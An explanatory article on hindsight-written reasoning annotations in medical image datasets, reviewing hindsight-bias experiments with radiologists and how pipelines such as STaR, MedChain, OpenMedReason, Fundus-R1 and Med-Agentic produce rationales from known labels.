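# Hindsight-written reasoning annotations for medical images: how knowing the answer in advance shapes the rationale

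## What is a hindsight-written rationale, and why do medical image datasets contain them?

A hindsight-written rationale is an explanation of how to get from a medical image to a diagnosis, written by a person or an AI model with prior access to the diagnosis. Developers use large collections of these rationales to teach AI models to reason about X-rays, scans and photographs of skin. The text reads as if the writer was working the case out, but the writer started from the diagnosis and looked for reasons that lead to it.

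Take a chest X-ray that a dataset files under "pneumonia". Here are two invented rationales for it. A radiologist who has only the image might write:

> There is a hazy patch at the right base, blurring the edge of the diaphragm. It could be infection, or a bit of collapsed lung, since the patient has not breathed in fully and both bases look dense. I can't see any fluid around the lung. On balance I think this is pneumonia, but I would want a second view.

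A writer who has the word "pneumonia" on the screen and the task of explaining it might write:

> The right lower lobe shows dense consolidation with air bronchograms, a typical sign of bacterial pneumonia. The left lung is clear and there is no fluid around the lungs. The findings are diagnostic of pneumonia.

(Consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid instead of air; air bronchograms are the dark, branching airways that stand out against it.)

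Both texts reach the same diagnosis. The blind reader considered a collapsed lung and named the extra view that would help decide. The writer with the label mentions no alternative and reports air bronchograms, which the blind reader did not. The blind reader may have missed them, or the other writer may have added them because pneumonia often comes with them. The wording doesn't show which happened, so someone has to check the image. The blind reader could also easily have decided on collapse, which would have left the dataset with a rationale that contradicts its label, and writing from the label avoids that risk.

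The doubt in the blind version is realistic. *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) recorded the spoken reasoning of 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries over 50,312 chest X-rays. These readers hedged with words such as "may" or "cannot exclude" in 78.1% of rationales about pneumonia, against 47.7% for pneumothorax (air trapped outside the lung). They also agreed much less about which images showed pneumonia. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance where 1 is perfect, was 0.30 for pneumonia and 0.92 for pneumothorax.

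The word "pneumonia" in the example is the ground-truth label, the answer that the dataset treats as correct. The label can be wrong. Sharma and colleagues point out that the hospital report they use as a reference gives one radiologist's reading. A rationale is the written reasoning that leads from an image and a question to an answer, and many papers call it a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and write text, learn from rationales through supervised fine-tuning. Developers train an existing model further to reproduce example outputs token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model in training is usually called the student, and the model that wrote the examples, if a model did, is called the teacher. Because the student learns to reproduce the examples, it learns their style as well as their medical content.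 Before training, developers often apply a correctness filter, which keeps a rationale only if its final answer matches the label, as it does in both X-ray rationales above.

### Plentiful labels, scarce reasoning

Hospitals produce labels during routine care. A pathologist examines a biopsy, a radiologist dictates a report, and software can then extract a diagnosis from the report's text. Neither doctor has to record which features they looked at first, which other diagnoses they considered, or why they rejected them. Radiology reports come closest to recording this reasoning, but they condense it into findings and a conclusion.

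Mammography archives hold many images but usually lack written reasoning. *MammoExpert* (Dai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the existing archives. The largest, a British collection called OMI-DB, holds 3,072,878 images, and one from NYU Langone Health in New York holds 1,001,093. The annotation is usually a rectangle or an outline around the finding, sometimes with a standard risk score. Dai and colleagues built a dataset that includes the missing reasoning, but it covers 2,379 images, about one for every 1,300 in OMI-DB. Nine senior radiologists recorded what was visible, then the shape, margin and density of each lesion, then a conclusion.

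Specialist time explains most of the gap. *S-Chain* (Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) started from a public archive of brain MRI scans that already had a dementia grade for each patient. Three doctors chose slices, drew boxes around the relevant regions, described the abnormalities and graded them on standard rating scales, and then had to reach consensus. The roughly 12,000 images took about 2,100 hours of expert labor, or around ten minutes each. The 103,592 rationales in the chest X-ray project took a mean of 6.9 minutes each, or nearly 12,000 hours in total. For everyday text, as Le-Duc and colleagues note, developers can hire crowd workers or have a model write the examples. A medical rationale needs an expert's check, and each step should point to a particular part of the image.

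Many developers train on labels alone, but even a precise label leaves out the reasoning. *Think Before You Locate* (Dukre, Kolli and colleagues, 2026) addresses questions such as what has changed between two scans, where the label is a box around the new finding. To answer properly, a model has to match the anatomy across the images, ignore differences that come from the patient's position, and only then place the box. Training on the box alone rewards the right coordinates but doesn't teach those steps. A developer may therefore have many answers, hardly any written reasoning, and a model that can write fluent medical prose. The obvious way to save work is to have that model write the reasoning backwards from the answers.

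### Four ways to obtain a rationale

Rationales differ in who writes them and whether the writer sees the label. Each of the four resulting combinations has its own cost and typical fault.

Rationales written by **a person who does not know the label** are the nearest thing to a record of diagnosis as it happens, but they are rare. The chest X-ray project comes close. Sharma and colleagues wanted readers to form an independent impression, so their software withheld the original hospital report for about two minutes. However, the median rationale took 5.3 minutes and three quarters took at least 2.5, so most readers could have opened the report before they finished. These times don't show how many did, or how many then changed their text. Readers who worked through a series of images from one patient had also seen the reports on the earlier ones. A strictly answer-blind rationale would need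 the text to be final before any answer appears.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) asked 14 dermatologists to annotate 3,611 magnified photographs of moles and melanomas, all with biopsy results. They told the annotators each diagnosis and asked them to explain it by picking features from a fixed list and marking where on the skin each one appeared. They did this because a dermatologist who misdiagnosed a lesion would explain the wrong disease, and the image would be lost to the dataset. Many images could have been lost this way, since 109 clinicians in the same project who diagnosed such images without help reached a balanced accuracy of 66.2% (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles). The 14 annotators, all board-certified, would presumably have done better.

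One item on the dermatologists' list of permitted reasons shows how knowing the diagnosis can shape an explanation. They could call a lesion harmless because it was a "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that looks like a melanoma. It is hard to see how anyone could conclude this from the picture alone, since the mole looks malignant and the evidence that it is harmless comes from the biopsy. One annotator chose this reason for most of the harmless moles. The AI system that Chanda and colleagues trained on these annotations gave it as its most common explanation for a harmless mole, and many of the clinicians who later tested the system did not agree with that explanation.

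**A model that does not know the label** can write the rationale. The developer gives the model the image and the question, collects its attempts, and only then uses the label, to keep the attempts whose final answer matches it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, describe this as a standard recipe for text-only reasoning and call the output "answer-blind". The recipe also keeps lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, random guessing would match the label half the time. It also discards every image the model cannot diagnose, and a student has the most to learn from those images.

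One way to produce a hindsight-written rationale is to put the answer in a model's instructions and ask for reasoning that arrives at it. Lee and colleagues call the result "answer-conditioned". Dukre and colleagues produced 182,573 rationales this way, giving a large vision-language model the images, the question and the annotated box. They state that each rationale "explains a known answer rather than recording an independent search process". Because the model already has the answer, this method can produce a rationale for any image, however difficult. For the same reason, the correctness filter removes almost nothing. It can catch a wrongly copied box, but it cannot separate good reasoning from bad when the model always starts with the right answer.

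### STaR and the answer as a hint

The current practice of showing a model the answer began with work on text. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) designed *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner) to let a language model improve its own reasoning without a large set of human rationales, which they considered too expensive to collect for every kind of problem. The method starts with a few worked examples and many questions with known answers. The model writes a rationale and an answer for each question. The developers keep the rationales that led to the right answer, fine-tune the original model on them, and repeat the cycle with the improved model.

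In this loop, a question that the model gets wrong contributes no training example, so the model never learns from the problems that are hardest for it. Zelikman and colleagues therefore added a step called rationalization. For each failed question, they marked the correct answer in the prompt and asked for a rationale in the same style as before. One of their examples asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct, and the rationale ends with that answer. When they added such a rationale to the training set, they removed the hint, "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint".

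In their notation, a model that works unaided draws a rationale $r$ from the distribution $p(r \mid x)$, where $x$ is the question, and a model that is given the answer $y$ draws from $p(r \mid x, y)$. Zelikman and colleagues suggested that the second distribution may be a better source of good rationales, because many more of its samples reach the correct answer. The counterargument is that the student model will have to work from $p(r \mid x)$, because it won't be given the answer for a new patient. Lee and colleagues make this argument for mathematics, where they also measured a loss of accuracy in students trained on answer-conditioned rationales.

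STaR reported modestly higher accuracy with the hint. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy was 68.8% without rationalization and 72.5% with it, and on grade-school mathematics it was 10.1% and 10.7%. Sampling more varied attempts until one was correct instead produced worse models, because more of the correct answers then rested on incorrect reasoning.

The same paper includes an early example of a flawed rationale. One question asks where a man is if he buys coffee and waits for his wife to arrive from France, and the answer key says "train station". A model that had been given hints during training produced a rationale saying that people wait for flights at an airport, then answered "train station". The correctness filter keeps this example because the answer matches the key, even though the reasoning supports a different option. Zelikman and colleagues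 also warned that tasks with a high chance of guessing right, such as yes-or-no decisions, yield many poor rationales, and they left open how to filter them out. Their warning is relevant to medical image reading, a good part of which consists of yes-or-no decisions.

STaR used the hint only when the model failed without it. In the CommonsenseQA run, the model answered 78.2% of the training questions correctly without the hint and rationalization added another 8.5%, so about one training rationale in ten was written in hindsight. Every rationale in the corpus that Dukre and colleagues built was written that way.

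### Why it matters who knew what

People who check AI systems treat a rationale as evidence. Sharma and colleagues describe written reasoning as a way to see how a model reaches its decisions, which supports auditing and patient safety. They add that earlier research often found this reasoning misleading, because it was plausible but had little to do with what produced the answer. Researchers call a rationale faithful when it reflects what produced the answer. A clinician who reads a rationale that cites consolidation in the right lower lobe will look there, and will trust the diagnosis more if something is there. An auditor who investigates a missed cancer will search the rationale for the step that failed.

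Both uses assume that the stated findings came before the conclusion and had some influence on it, but in a hindsight-written rationale the conclusion came first. Suppose the patient in the opening example had a collapsed lung and the label was wrong. The blind reader's text would still contain some sign of the right answer, while the other text would contain a confident argument for the wrong one and nothing to make a reviewer suspicious. A student model trained on thousands of such texts learns to write the same way about patients whose diagnosis nobody yet knows.

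Explanations affect the people who read them. Chanda and colleagues had 116 clinicians diagnose skin lesions, first with only an AI system's diagnosis and later with its explanation as well. With explanations, the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12% and their trust in the system by about 18%. Their balanced accuracy rose from 72.3% to 73.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the system was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63% of the time without explanations and 67.9% of the time with them. That rise could also be due to chance, but it is worth testing in a larger trial because a persuasive explanation does the most harm when the diagnosis is wrong.

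## What does knowing the diagnosis do to a person who describes an image?

People who know how something turned out tend to believe that they could have predicted it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, Fischhoff (2003) gave Israeli students short accounts of a historical event or a psychotherapy patient, each with four possible outcomes. Some students read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence that said which outcome had occurred. Each group was told a different outcome, so most of these students learned a false outcome. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

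One account described a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. Students who did not know the ending gave the British a 33.8% chance of victory, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. A false ending had the same effect. Students who had read that the Gurkas won gave them a 38.4% chance, compared with 21.3% among students who did not know the ending. In all 24 comparisons of this kind in Fischhoff's experiment, people who had read an outcome rated it more likely than people who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

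The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students rated the relevance of each statement in the account on a seven-point scale. The statement that British officers became cautious only after some hard defeats scored 5.78 among students who believed the British had won and 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkas had. This matters for rationales because anyone who writes one has to choose the facts that seem relevant.

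Fischhoff then asked new groups to answer as if they did not know the ending. Their estimates still rose by 9.2 points, which was not reliably smaller than the earlier rise. If the same holds for doctors, a radiologist who tries to ignore a label will mostly fail.

Some of the shift may be justified. Fischhoff concedes that people can learn from an outcome, for instance that the Nepalese climate hurt the British more than expected. A biopsy result is also evidence about a patient, and a doctor should consider it. The problem arises when the doctor, or someone who reads the doctor's explanation, assumes that the image alone would have supported the same judgment.

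Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts and records two as failures, including one by Seda and colleagues in 2025. The successful attempt had 890 participants and repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the ending. Because Fischhoff's experiments concerned colonial wars, the experiments with doctors and images are more relevant here.

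### Judging it obvious and seeing it more clearly

A radiologist who learns that an X-ray with a faint shadow came from a patient with lung cancer may now rate the shadow as obvious, even if it looks the same as before. The shadow may also look clearer to the radiologist, which researchers call visual hindsight bias. The two effects are hard to separate because both lead the radiologist to report the shadow.

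*Visual hindsight bias for abnormal mammograms in radiologists* (Schill, Gray and Brady, 2023) describes an early experiment in which Harley, Carlsen and Loftus showed people a blurred photograph of a celebrity that slowly sharpened, and noted when they recognized the face. When later asked to indicate how blurred the picture had been at that moment, participants consistently chose a blurrier picture than the true one, as if they had "seen it all along". *We Saw It All Along* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2004) reports a similar error in adults and in children as young as three. Those who already knew what a blurred object was overestimated how soon someone their own age would identify it.

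Both experiments are about what people think they or others could see. Schill and colleagues also describe an experiment that tested recognition itself, which comes closest to the situation of a writer who has been given the label. Sadr and Sinha showed people a word just before a picture of an object hidden in visual noise. People recognized the object more easily when the word named it than when the word was unrelated. The pictures came in mixed order, so participants could not simply carry over an interpretation from the previous picture.

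*The effect of visual hindsight bias on radiologist perception* (Chen, Littlefair and colleagues, 2020) tested whether knowing about a nodule affects how radiologists see it. Sixteen radiologists each viewed 15 chest X-rays, each containing a single lung nodule (a small round spot, sometimes a cancer). They first reduced the blur on each image until they could detect the nodule, then increased it until the nodule disappeared. The two stopping points should match if knowing about the nodule made no difference, but they differed significantly, and the effect was larger for faint nodules. Experienced radiologists did no better than less experienced ones.

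Chen and colleagues then explained hindsight bias to the radiologists, asked them to counteract it and ran the task again. This time the difference was gone (p = 0.97). Schill and colleagues point out that the radiologists may simply have changed their answers to suit the researchers. A warning had not helped the people who judged celebrity faces. Another weakness of the blur task is that someone who watches a nodule gradually fade may keep reporting it out of habit after it is no longer visible.

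### The mammogram experiment

Schill and colleagues designed their experiment to rule out that kind of habit. They tested 34 radiologists at a 2019 conference in Chicago (the abstract gives 40, but the methods and statistics fit 34). The radiologists read an average of 2,100 mammograms a year. Every image was abnormal. Half showed a mass and half showed a calcification, a deposit of calcium in the breast.

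Each mammogram came in five versions, ranging from clean to 45% noise. Radiologists saw a version for three seconds, then rated on a six-point scale how confident they were that it showed a mass or a calcification. They worked through the mammograms in blocks of six. Some blocks began with the clean images and became noisier, while others began with the noisiest and became clearer. Within each noise level, the six images appeared in random order, and the researchers chose images with similar breast outlines to make repeats harder to spot. Nobody told the radiologists which abnormality an image contained, so any advantage in the blocks that began with clean images came from having already seen those images.

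The researchers expected the advantage to appear in the noisiest images, which provide the least visual information. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a radiologist rates a randomly chosen calcification as more like a calcification than a randomly chosen mass. Guessing gives 0.5. On the noisiest images, the same radiologists had an AUC of 0.60 when they had seen the clean versions first and 0.55 when they had not, a difference of about five correct choices per hundred such pairs. The difference is statistically reliable (p = 0.005) and medium by the usual convention (standardized effect of 0.51). Averaged over all five noise levels, seeing the clean image first made no detectable difference.

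The radiologists' knowledge therefore helped them slightly to see something that was really there. Every image had an abnormality, so Schill and colleagues did not test whether hindsight helps a radiologist tell a normal breast from an abnormal one. They also gave the radiologists a better picture, whereas an annotator with a label usually gets only a word, so their results don't show how a word, especially a wrong one, affects what someone sees.

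### Findings that follow the diagnosis

In *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992) asked four expert radiologists to read 50 chest X-rays of children, half of whom had bronchiolitis, a viral infection of the small airways. On each film the radiologists marked five features, such as overinflated lungs and consolidation, as present, absent or equivocal, and then rated how likely the disease was. Each film came with a one-line clinical history describing either a child with fever, cough and rapid breathing or a healthy child about to have an operation. For each of 26 borderline films, two radiologists were given the sick child's history and the other two the healthy child's.

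The radiologists reported about half a feature more per film when they were given the history of illness. The effect was concentrated in children who did not have the disease. On their films, the radiologists reported a given feature in 28% of readings with the sick child's history and in 14% with the healthy child's. On the films of children who did have bronchiolitis, the history made no difference (32% and 34%). The experiment had only four readers, and excluding the "equivocal" marks made the overall effect marginal (p = 0.09). Still, the doubling in children without the disease came from one line of clinical history, which only hints at a diagnosis.

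Radiologists' own impression of a diagnosis can shape the findings they report, even when nobody gives them one. In a preliminary experiment, three radiologists marked the features on the same films twice, a week apart, with no history and no request for a diagnosis. When a radiologist changed several marks on a film, the changes tended to be all toward disease or all toward health. The radiologists had apparently formed an overall impression and settled the doubtful features to fit it. A rationale written without knowing the answer can therefore also start from a hunch and then find evidence for it. But that hunch comes from the image, which is all a model will have when it reads a new patient's scan.

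Norman and colleagues do not regard this as simply a mistake. A heart can look enlarged because the patient was turned slightly to one side, and a doctor needs the wider picture to decide whether the enlargement is real. A correct diagnosis can also help a doctor notice features they would otherwise miss. Brooks, LeBlanc and Norman (2000), in *On the Difficulty of Noticing Obvious Features in Patient Appearance*, showed head-and-shoulder photographs of patients to medical students and experts. Both groups reported more of the key features when the researchers suggested the correct diagnosis. The researchers attributed this gain to better detection of features that were in the photographs, and ruled out a greater general readiness to say that a feature was present.

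The suggested diagnosis in that experiment was correct, but LeBlanc, Dore and colleagues gave students electrocardiograms (traces of the heart's electrical activity) with either the correct diagnosis or a plausible alternative. They asked the students to report every feature they could see, and the suggested diagnosis strongly influenced what the students reported. The researchers had hoped that considering only three possible diagnoses instead of ten would help students resist the suggestion, but it made no difference.

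### Looking again at old images

Radiologists often have to re-examine an image when they already know the outcome, for example when a patient sues. Schill and colleagues describe a case in which a radiologist read an elderly man's chest X-ray as normal. The man later became ill, a new scan showed a mass, and he died of it. His family sued. A second radiologist, who knew about the mass, saw it on the original X-ray.

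In large reviews of past images, reviewers have judged many cancers to be visible on images taken before the diagnosis. Schill and colleagues cite a lung cancer screening program in which two or three physicians had read each X-ray as normal. Reviewers later found a tumor "visible in retrospect" in 82% of the cases, up to 53 months before the diagnosis. *Misses on mammo range from typical to nonspecific findings*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a review of 1,083 breast cancers detected by screening between 1994 and 1996. An earlier mammogram was available for 493 of them. An expert compared the earlier and later images and judged that 286 of these cancers (58%) had been visible on the earlier one.

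"Visible" in these reviews means visible to someone who knows that there is a cancer and roughly where it is. Radiologists reviewed 172 breast cancers that had some perceptible sign on an earlier mammogram and found the sign subtle and nonspecific in 137. Most of the blinded readers thought that signs like these did not justify calling the patient back. The reviewers who knew the outcome agreed, so a person can know about a cancer and still admit that the early image gave no good reason to suspect it. It may have helped that the reviewers had to answer directly whether the sign justified a callback.

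Some early images show no sign of the disease that is diagnosed later. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* (Zwaan and Singh, 2015) gives the example of a patient with a cough and a slight fever who is diagnosed with flu. Two days later the fever is higher, and an X-ray shows pneumonia. The first doctor may have missed a sign, or the pneumonia may not have been there yet. An image dataset can have the same problem if its labels come from a patient's final diagnosis and its images from an earlier visit. An annotator who has to explain "pneumonia" on the earlier image may then be looking for something that had not yet developed.

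*Outcomes Knowledge May Bias Radiological Decision-making* (Littlefair, Brennan and Mello-Thoms, 2016) compared uninformed and informed reading by the same twelve board-certified radiologists, who searched 40 chest X-rays, half of them normal, for nodules. The first time, they knew only that the patients had been coughing for more than three weeks. Two weeks later they read the same images again, unaware that they were repeats. This time the researchers told them that every patient had been diagnosed with lung cancer six months after the X-ray, and in which lobe the tumor appeared, although this was untrue for the normal X-rays.

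| | Knew only of a cough | Believed in a later tumor in a named lobe |
|---|---|---|
| Nodules marked in the right place | 35% | 45% |
| Nodules found per reader, among the five faintest | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Wrong marks outside the named lobe, all readers | 219 | 68 |
| Wrong marks inside the named lobe, all readers | 115 | 153 |
| Wrong marks inside the named lobe on normal X-rays, per reader | 4.2 | 7.8 |

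The informed radiologists found more real nodules, and most of the gain came from the faintest ones. They also marked nearly twice as many nonexistent nodules in the named lobes of healthy people. The informed reading always came second, so practice could explain part of the improvement, but it would not explain why wrong marks became rarer everywhere except in the named lobe.

The fall in wrong marks elsewhere, from 219 to 68, suggests that the radiologists paid less attention to the rest of the lung. That reduced their errors here, but it could also lead an annotator to leave out a second disease. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* cites an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan, and about 83% of the radiologists missed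 it.

In these experiments, knowledge had the most influence when the image gave the least information. Chen and colleagues found more bias with faint nodules, and Schill and colleagues found an effect only in the noisiest mammograms. Littlefair's radiologists gained almost nothing on the most obvious nodules, going from 5.1 to 5.2 out of seven. The label is therefore likely to shape the description most for the difficult images that a writer without the label would get wrong.

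### From marks on a checklist to written reasons

The doctors in these experiments clicked on images, completed checklists or rated their confidence. None were asked to write a full rationale, so any conclusion about the text in a dataset is an inference. The inference is fairly safe for individual findings, since a radiologist who ticks "consolidation" on a form would presumably also write it in a sentence. It is less safe for other qualities of a rationale, such as how much doubt it expresses or how many alternatives it considers.

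Fischhoff's third experiment provides a little evidence on written reasons. Students guessed how other students, who did not know the ending, had judged the same accounts, and most also wrote down reasons for their answers. Fischhoff could not find a workable way to analyze the content of these reasons, but students who knew the ending consistently gave more of them than students who did not. He suggested that knowing what happened may help people decide where to look for reasons and what to accept as one.

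He also compared hindsight to solving a maze backwards from the exit. Someone who does this finds the path easily but doesn't notice where a person coming from the entrance could get lost. If doctors write this way, a hindsight-written rationale should contain many supporting findings and few wrong turns. Researchers could test this directly by having the same radiologists write about the same images with and without the diagnosis, then comparing the texts.

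### Case reports, textbooks and expert annotations

Much of the written reasoning in medicine comes from people who already knew the diagnosis. Doctors usually publish a case report after a biopsy, an operation or the course of the disease has settled the diagnosis. Textbook authors and lecturers who caption teaching slides choose images that illustrate a known disease. As Norman and colleagues observe, medical texts usually list the features before they name the disorder, and often introduce the diagnosis with a word like "therefore". This order suggests that the doctor worked from the features to the diagnosis, even if the diagnosis came first.

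The author of a case report often has little but memory to rely on because, as Zwaan and Singh note, the medical record may not include the doctor's deliberations. They discuss a 48-year-old woman who came to an emergency room with abdominal pain. Her doctor considered a bowel obstruction, discussed it with her, and decided to try a constipation medicine first to spare her a CT scan. She came back the next day, and a scan showed an obstruction from a hernia near the navel. A panel of experts debated whether the first doctor had made an error, and the answer depended on how likely the hernia had seemed on the first day. If the notes had not recorded the doctor's thinking, someone writing up the case later would have had to estimate that likelihood while knowing about the hernia, and would probably have set it too high.

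An explanation of a medical image can point out signs that an unprepared reader would miss. Three quarters of the photographs that Brooks and colleagues used came from textbooks, where each one illustrated a supposedly obvious sign of disease. Experts and students often missed these signs. When the researchers described the signs in words, diagnostic accuracy rose by about 20% in both groups. The signs were clearly there, so a caption that pointed them out would have been correct, but it would not have shown how easily an expert misses them.

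Datasets built from such sources contain this hindsight even before an AI model adds its own. MedCaseReasoning takes its diagnostic cases and their reasoning from published case reports. The training rationales for Skin-R1, a model for diagnosing skin disease, draw on textbooks. Experts wrote these sources, and the diagnoses are usually well established. Many case reports also discuss the alternatives that the doctors ruled out, but the author chose which ones to mention after learning the diagnosis. Even if a developer hides the final diagnosis from a model and asks it to work through the case, the model still receives facts that the author selected with the diagnosis in mind.

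Expert annotation can introduce hindsight more directly. The dermatologists who explained known diagnoses for Chanda and colleagues were in much the same position as Littlefair's informed radiologists, except that the dermatologists' diagnoses came from biopsies and were mostly right. The experiments on doctors suggest that such annotators will find some genuine features they would have missed without the diagnosis. They may also interpret a doubtful border or a faint patch of color as support for the diagnosis, and the finished annotation will look the same in both cases.

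## How do models write rationales from a known label?

Rationales written by models are often better documented than those written by dermatologists. Developers often publish the exact instructions they gave a model, so readers can check what it received, how it had to write, and which outputs the developers discarded. A dermatologist who explains a known diagnosis leaves an annotation but no account of how the diagnosis influenced it.

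In five projects from 2026, the model that writes the rationale has privileged information, meaning information that the student model will not have when it reads a new patient's image. This can be the diagnosis, a box around a lesion, the caption under a figure in a medical journal, or a textbook description of what the disease usually looks like.

### Drafting and rewriting with the answer in view

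Each rationale in MedChain, a collection by Dukre and colleagues, starts from a series of medical images, a question about how they relate, and the correct box.

FlemingVL-38B, a medical vision-language model, writes a first draft. Dukre and colleagues chose it from six candidates after comparing the candidates' rationales for the same 100 examples. It receives the images, the question and the ground-truth bounding box, and has to write as an experienced radiologist might reason. It names the type of scan and the anatomy, interprets the question, describes the images, argues for one region and gives the coordinates. The developers told the model not to mention that it had the box, but the same instructions required it to finish by indicating that the region corresponds to the "ground-truth bounding box", which is hard to do without revealing that it had the box. The drafts read like captions.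 They described each image separately and rarely compared them, although answering the question requires a comparison.

A much larger general model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, then writes the final version. It receives the images again, along with the question, the task type, the box and, in most cases, the draft. Dukre and colleagues told the model that the box was already correct and asked it to explain why, but to "behave as if you do not know the answer yet". They asked it to describe what is visible inside the box and what sets that region apart from nearby alternatives, without describing a search for the coordinates. They also asked it to sound like a clinician or a radiology teacher and to include one or two "self-reflection questions and corrections".

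These self-corrections differ from a radiologist's doubts because the model already has the right box. A radiologist who wonders whether a spot is a nodule or a blood vessel seen end-on may decide either way, but any doubt the model writes has to end at that box. The number of doubts is also the same for easy and hard images. A model trained on these rationales can pick up the habit. In one of the examples Dukre and colleagues selected for illustration, their trained model's output raises the same nodule-or-vessel question about a spot on a CT scan and concludes that it is a nodule.

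Software then discards badly formatted outputs and any whose final box differs from the annotated one. It retries the failures, applies a quality threshold and removes duplicates. The two writing stages took about 2,480 GPU-hours, or 49 seconds of GPU time for each rationale kept. The chest X-ray readers spent nearly seven minutes on each rationale they dictated.

Baghbanzadeh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *OPENMEDREASON*, started without labels, using figures from biomedical papers with their captions and the passages that discuss them. The model GPT-5 mini identified which kinds of question the text could support. Text that gave a diagnosis also had to explain the basis for it. The model then wrote an exam-style question with answer options and marked the correct one. The question could not describe what the image shows, and a reader with only the text should not be able to answer it.

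The label therefore comes from the paper, along with its authors' hindsight. The pipeline then adds more hindsight, because OctoMed, a medical vision-language model, drafts a rationale from the image, the paper's text, the question and the correct answer. GPT-5 mini removes claims that it finds in neither the image nor the text, and arranges the rest in a fixed order: what the image shows, the patient's circumstances, what the findings mean, and why they lead to the answer.

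A stronger model, GPT-5, accepts or rejects the result. It should reject a rationale that makes an unsupported claim, fails to lead to the answer, could equally well lead to another option, or contains mostly background. Baghbanzadeh and colleagues discard rejected examples rather than repair them. About 196,000 examples came through this process. GPT-5 mini generated the rationales for about 250,000 more, which come from existing sets of medical questions.

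The paper's text helps keep the reasoning medically accurate, but it can also put unsupported findings into a rationale. Baghbanzadeh and colleagues accept a claim if the question, the image or the text supports it, and they forbid the editing model to mention the caption or the article. Suppose a caption describes a liver lesion that brightened after contrast dye was injected, but the figure shows only the scan from before the injection. The brightening is relevant and has a source, so it could pass the check, and the rationale would present it as visible in the image. The student model could then learn to report brightening that its input images don't show.

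These rationales express little doubt partly by design. The editing model was told to "avoid hedging unless genuine uncertainty is unavoidable" and not to argue mainly by eliminating options. The checking model had to reject long discussions of what the patient does not have. The instructions discourage elimination because a model can often rule out options on a multiple-choice test without looking closely at the image. But a writer with the answer key will seldom find uncertainty unavoidable. The chest X-ray readers, who had to commit to an answer themselves, hedged in most of their rationales about pneumonia.

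### Separating the observation from the explanation

In *Fundus-R1*, Deng, Wei and colleagues (2026) worked with 168,938 retinal images from public datasets. More than 94% had a label for the whole image but no marks showing where the signs of disease were. The researchers found that a general model reasoned badly when it was given an image and its label and left to connect the two freely. In one case it wrongly argued that the absence of retinal lesions supported a diagnosis of glaucoma. They therefore used separate models to look at the image and to explain the label.

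A photograph might be labeled "moderate non-proliferative diabetic retinopathy", a stage of the damage that diabetes does to the retina's blood vessels. The language model Qwen3-Max searches public eye-care references for the signs of this stage in this type of image. The references list several microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessels) and small hemorrhages, no abnormal new vessels, and sometimes fatty deposits or pale "cotton-wool" spots. Software turns these descriptions into a checklist. A vision-language model then checks the photograph for each item five times, and an item counts as a finding if the model reports it at least three times. For the few images with marked lesions, the marks replace the model's checks.

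Finally, Qwen3-Max receives the question, the correct answer, the reference knowledge and the list of findings. It summarizes the findings, connects them to the reference knowledge and ends with the answer. It does not receive the image, so it depends on the listed findings. The vision-language model does receive the image, but the question it answers does not name the diagnosis.

The label still affects what the vision-language model looks for, because the checklist depends on it. For diabetic retinopathy, the list includes signs of more advanced disease, so the model can report something that contradicts the grade. But it can't report signs that aren't on the list, such as those of an unrelated eye disease. Littlefair's informed radiologists similarly marked less outside the named lobe. The model's answers are also unreliable. On photographs with known lesions, it detected six signs with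 a mean sensitivity of 66.2% (the share of real signs it found) and a mean specificity of 64.7% (the share of absent signs it correctly called absent).

Qwen3-Max then checks the finished rationales for missing or incorrect findings and for knowledge that doesn't fit the label. It rejected nearly half of them. This check may favor typical patients. If the vision-language model misses a sign listed as essential in the references, the writer can leave the sign out or invent it, and the rationale can be rejected for either. A photograph in which the essential signs are faint or absent is therefore less likely to contribute a rationale. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their rationales are reverse-engineered and "inevitably contain errors", and treat them as weak supervision.

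In *Med-Agentic*, Zhou, Sheng and Shen (2026) also built rationales from separate observations. They defined 14 kinds, including color, density, margin and location, and used a single model, Gemini 3 Flash, to write them. For a lesion's margin, for example, they gave the model the image, usually with the region to examine, and a passage that names the diagnosis and describes its typical appearance. They told the model not to use disease names and to write as if it had not been given this information. When a dataset supplied a bounding box, they told the model to "act as if you discovered the lesion yourself".

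The model must therefore judge whether a margin is irregular just after reading that the disease typically causes irregular margins. In the experiment by Norman and colleagues, a one-line history that only hinted at illness swayed radiologists. Gemini received a stronger cue, the diagnosis itself along with a description of what to expect.

The same model next writes a plan for the examination. It receives the diagnosis and the results of the available observations, and selects the observations that a doctor who didn't know the diagnosis would need. The plan must read as if nobody had made those observations yet. For example, it may propose checking for fluid, but it may not justify a step by saying that the results show fluid.

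In the last step, the model receives the image, the plan, the selected observations and the diagnosis, and writes about 40 words that connect them. Zhou and colleagues told it to make the text feel like "a natural, forward-deduction process from visual evidence to diagnosis". The image helps keep the model accurate, but the model may not mention any visual detail that is missing from the observations. Gemini wrote three quarters of the rationales this way. For the rest, software joined existing observations in an order set by clinicians, such as the whole image before the details.

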